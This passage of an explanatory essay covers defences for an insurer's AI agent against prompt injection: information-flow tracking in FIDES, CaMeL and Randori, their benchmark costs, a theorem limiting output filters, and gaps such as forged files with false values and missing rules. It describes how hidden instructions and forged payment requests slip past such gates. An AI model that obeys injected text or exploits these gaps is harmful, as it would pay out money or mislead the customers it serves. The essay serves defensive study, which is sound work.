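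FIDES stops restricted data from flowing directly into an output, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. It therefore doesn't guarantee noninterference, which Costa and colleagues argue would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. They also leave out clues such as response times. The insurer could remove that clue from its letters by sending them all at a fixed hour.

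CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the work more strictly. One model writes a short program from the user's request before seeing any outside data. A second model, again without tools, extracts facts from documents. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules at every tool call. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a hidden instruction in a document can then change a value but can't redirect the model that wrote the program.

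### What the tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings where some of the data contain hidden instructions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when no attack was present, using the older model GPT-4o:

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
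| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES's average task completion rate across the four settings was about 8 points higher than that of the basic agent with the same checks, but about 34 points lower than that of the basic agent without them. With o1, a stronger model at the time, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points.

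In return, FIDES's checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 on the unprotected agent to none, by the researchers' count. The benchmark's own scoring counted three against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. The result is a best case, because they marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. An insurer won't know where an attack will come from when it decides which of its data an outsider could alter.

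Several groups have measured how CaMeL affects agents' performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's rules about data, so the drop comes only from separating the plan from the data.

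The rules can also reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. When Garby and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, it completed 67% to 71% of runs without the rules and 37.5% with them. With so few tasks, each figure is uncertain by more than 20 points in either direction. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports tests of an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on a typical task.

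Tracking can also fail because of engineering gaps. Garby and colleagues found data flows that CaMeL's interpreter misses, and built their own interpreter with computer-checked proofs to rule out such errors. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent instructs another. If the first agent puts text from an untrusted document into its instructions, the second agent treats that text as trusted. Sending data and instructions through separate channels fixed this and lowered success by only another 3.2 points on average.

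The spread of restrictive labels is harder to avoid. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data, and they measured the share of calls that carried a sensitive label. With five agents and four calls that introduced sensitive data, routing messages through one coordinator raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections, because the coordinator picked up every label that passed through it.

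Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them lowered the share of calls with a sensitive label, but even the ideal layout left many. More agents also mean more connections to monitor. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

The insurer needs this too. The $4,200 may depend on an internal assessor's report that the customer isn't allowed to read, but the customer has to learn the amount. A rule could release that number and keep the rest of the report restricted. Someone would still have to judge whether the number is harmless, so each exception requires a decision that the labels were supposed to replace.

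Newer systems try to reduce this drawback. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent recover, rather than ending the run, when labels block a step. Its utility scores in tests ranged from 64.2% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *GIF* (2026) notes that any word a language model reads may slightly affect any later word, so a ban on all influence is too strict. It measures how much an output reveals about a piece of the input, so that a rule can apply only above a certain amount. The insurer would have to choose that amount, and a single word may be enough to reveal a fraud investigation.

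### When the harm lies in the meaning

The rule that a letter must not mislead the customer has no exact test, so the insurer has to rely on a person or a language model to check it. Better models may never close this gap, because *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that in some settings no practical filter can.

Their result has three ingredients:

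- **A language model M** produces harmless outputs.
- **A measure of harm** gives every output a score, with zero for harmless. It stands for what the output would actually do in the world. The filter may have learned from scored examples, but can't look up the score of a new output.
- **An output filter** reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether to reject the answer. It may run for longer than the model, but its running time must be polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's own running time.

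The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have proposed several, each relying on an unproven assumption that some calculation is hard.

Under this assumption, for every model M there is another model M′ that is about as fast and whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no filter of this kind can tell the two models' outputs apart.

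The filter therefore rejects outputs from both models at practically the same rate. If it blocks 1% of the harmless outputs, it catches only about 1% of the harmful ones. To catch 90% of the harmful outputs, it would have to block about 90% of the harmless ones. A more powerful filter doesn't help if it stays within the limit on running time.

The theorem shows that such a model and such a measure of harm exist. Ball and colleagues constructed both for the proof, so it doesn't show that any model in use behaves this way, or that a misleading letter is this hard to recognise. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks, and they conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that no filter can be guaranteed to work for every model and every kind of harm. Testing is still needed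 to find out how many bad letters from the insurer's own agent a gate catches.

The result also has little bearing on narrow, structured outputs. Ball and colleagues note that filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine, as with a payment over $5,000 without approval. If the validator calculates the exact amount and takes the account from the customer's record, only one payment instruction is acceptable and the gate requires no judgment. The insurer can reduce the problem by moving more decisions into such fields, as with the clause numbers.

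### The right form with false content

A field can have the right type and still contain a false value. FIDES can allow an untrusted document to influence an action through a yes-or-no answer, because one bit leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction. But if a forged email changes the answer to "Did the customer report the leak in time?" to "yes", the insurer may pay thousands of dollars that it doesn't owe.

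Garby and colleagues tested their agent, Randori, in 1,296 attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in 2. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the file contained a false payment request. Labels can prevent this only by blocking every payment based on a file of this kind, including genuine payments.

Randori could make these payments because its program is allowed to declare selected data trustworthy. Removing that permission stopped the attack but also blocked some legitimate work. The share of completed runs fell from 64.6% to 54.2% with one model and from 75% to 62.5% with another. Garby and colleagues found similar remaining cases in the published results of other systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, and regard them as the limit of defences that track data.

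The gate can catch a false value if it has a second source to check against. It can compare the plumber's invoice with a price list, or the account number with the one the customer registered when buying the policy. Without a second source, no gate can tell a false invoice from a true one with the same wording.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Suppose a new law requires every rejection letter to name the insurance ombudsman, and nobody at the insurer adds a rule for this. Letters that don't name the ombudsman still pass, because the gate checks letters only against the rules it has. Signing the manifest doesn't help, just as it didn't help when a model left out a requirement before signing.

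According to *SPA* (2026), detailed policies for individual tools can express conditions that simple labels can't, but the guarantee then depends on people writing each policy correctly and completely.

The best general protection is a gate that refuses anything that no rule allows. If a developer adds a tool for issuing refunds and forgets to write a rule for it, this gate blocks every refund and somebody soon complains. With a gate that allows everything by default, the same mistake could go unnoticed for months.

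Refusing by default doesn't catch a rejection letter that fails to mention the ombudsman, because rejection letters are a permitted output and no rule requires that sentence. The insurer needs a named person who follows changes in the law and updates the rules. Each complaint that reveals a missing rule should also lead to a new rule and a new test case. Nobody can prove that the list of rules is complete, since there is no full list of possible harms to compare it with.

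### Effects that come before the check

The agent gathers the facts for a letter before the gate checks it, and gathering them can have effects that refusing the letter does not undo. An enquiry to a credit agency may leave an entry in the customer's credit record. A web search that combines the customer's name with an illness gives both to the search company.

If the insurer treats such queries as exits, the gate can check them before they run, so engineering can mostly close this gap. The gate cannot check queries made by tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, but the insurer can turn those tools off or keep customer data out of any request that uses them.

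An agent can also rehearse in a simulation. Randori writes its program and runs it in a simulated world with artificial data, correcting errors until the program works. It runs the program on the real accounts only after that, so failed attempts don't leave half-finished payments or repeated enquiries behind. The insurer could do the same with an invented customer and have the gate examine every query the program makes during the rehearsal.

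The rehearsal shows only the effects that somebody built into the simulation. If the simulated credit agency returns a score but doesn't record the enquiry, neither the agent nor the gate will detect that the real agency records it.
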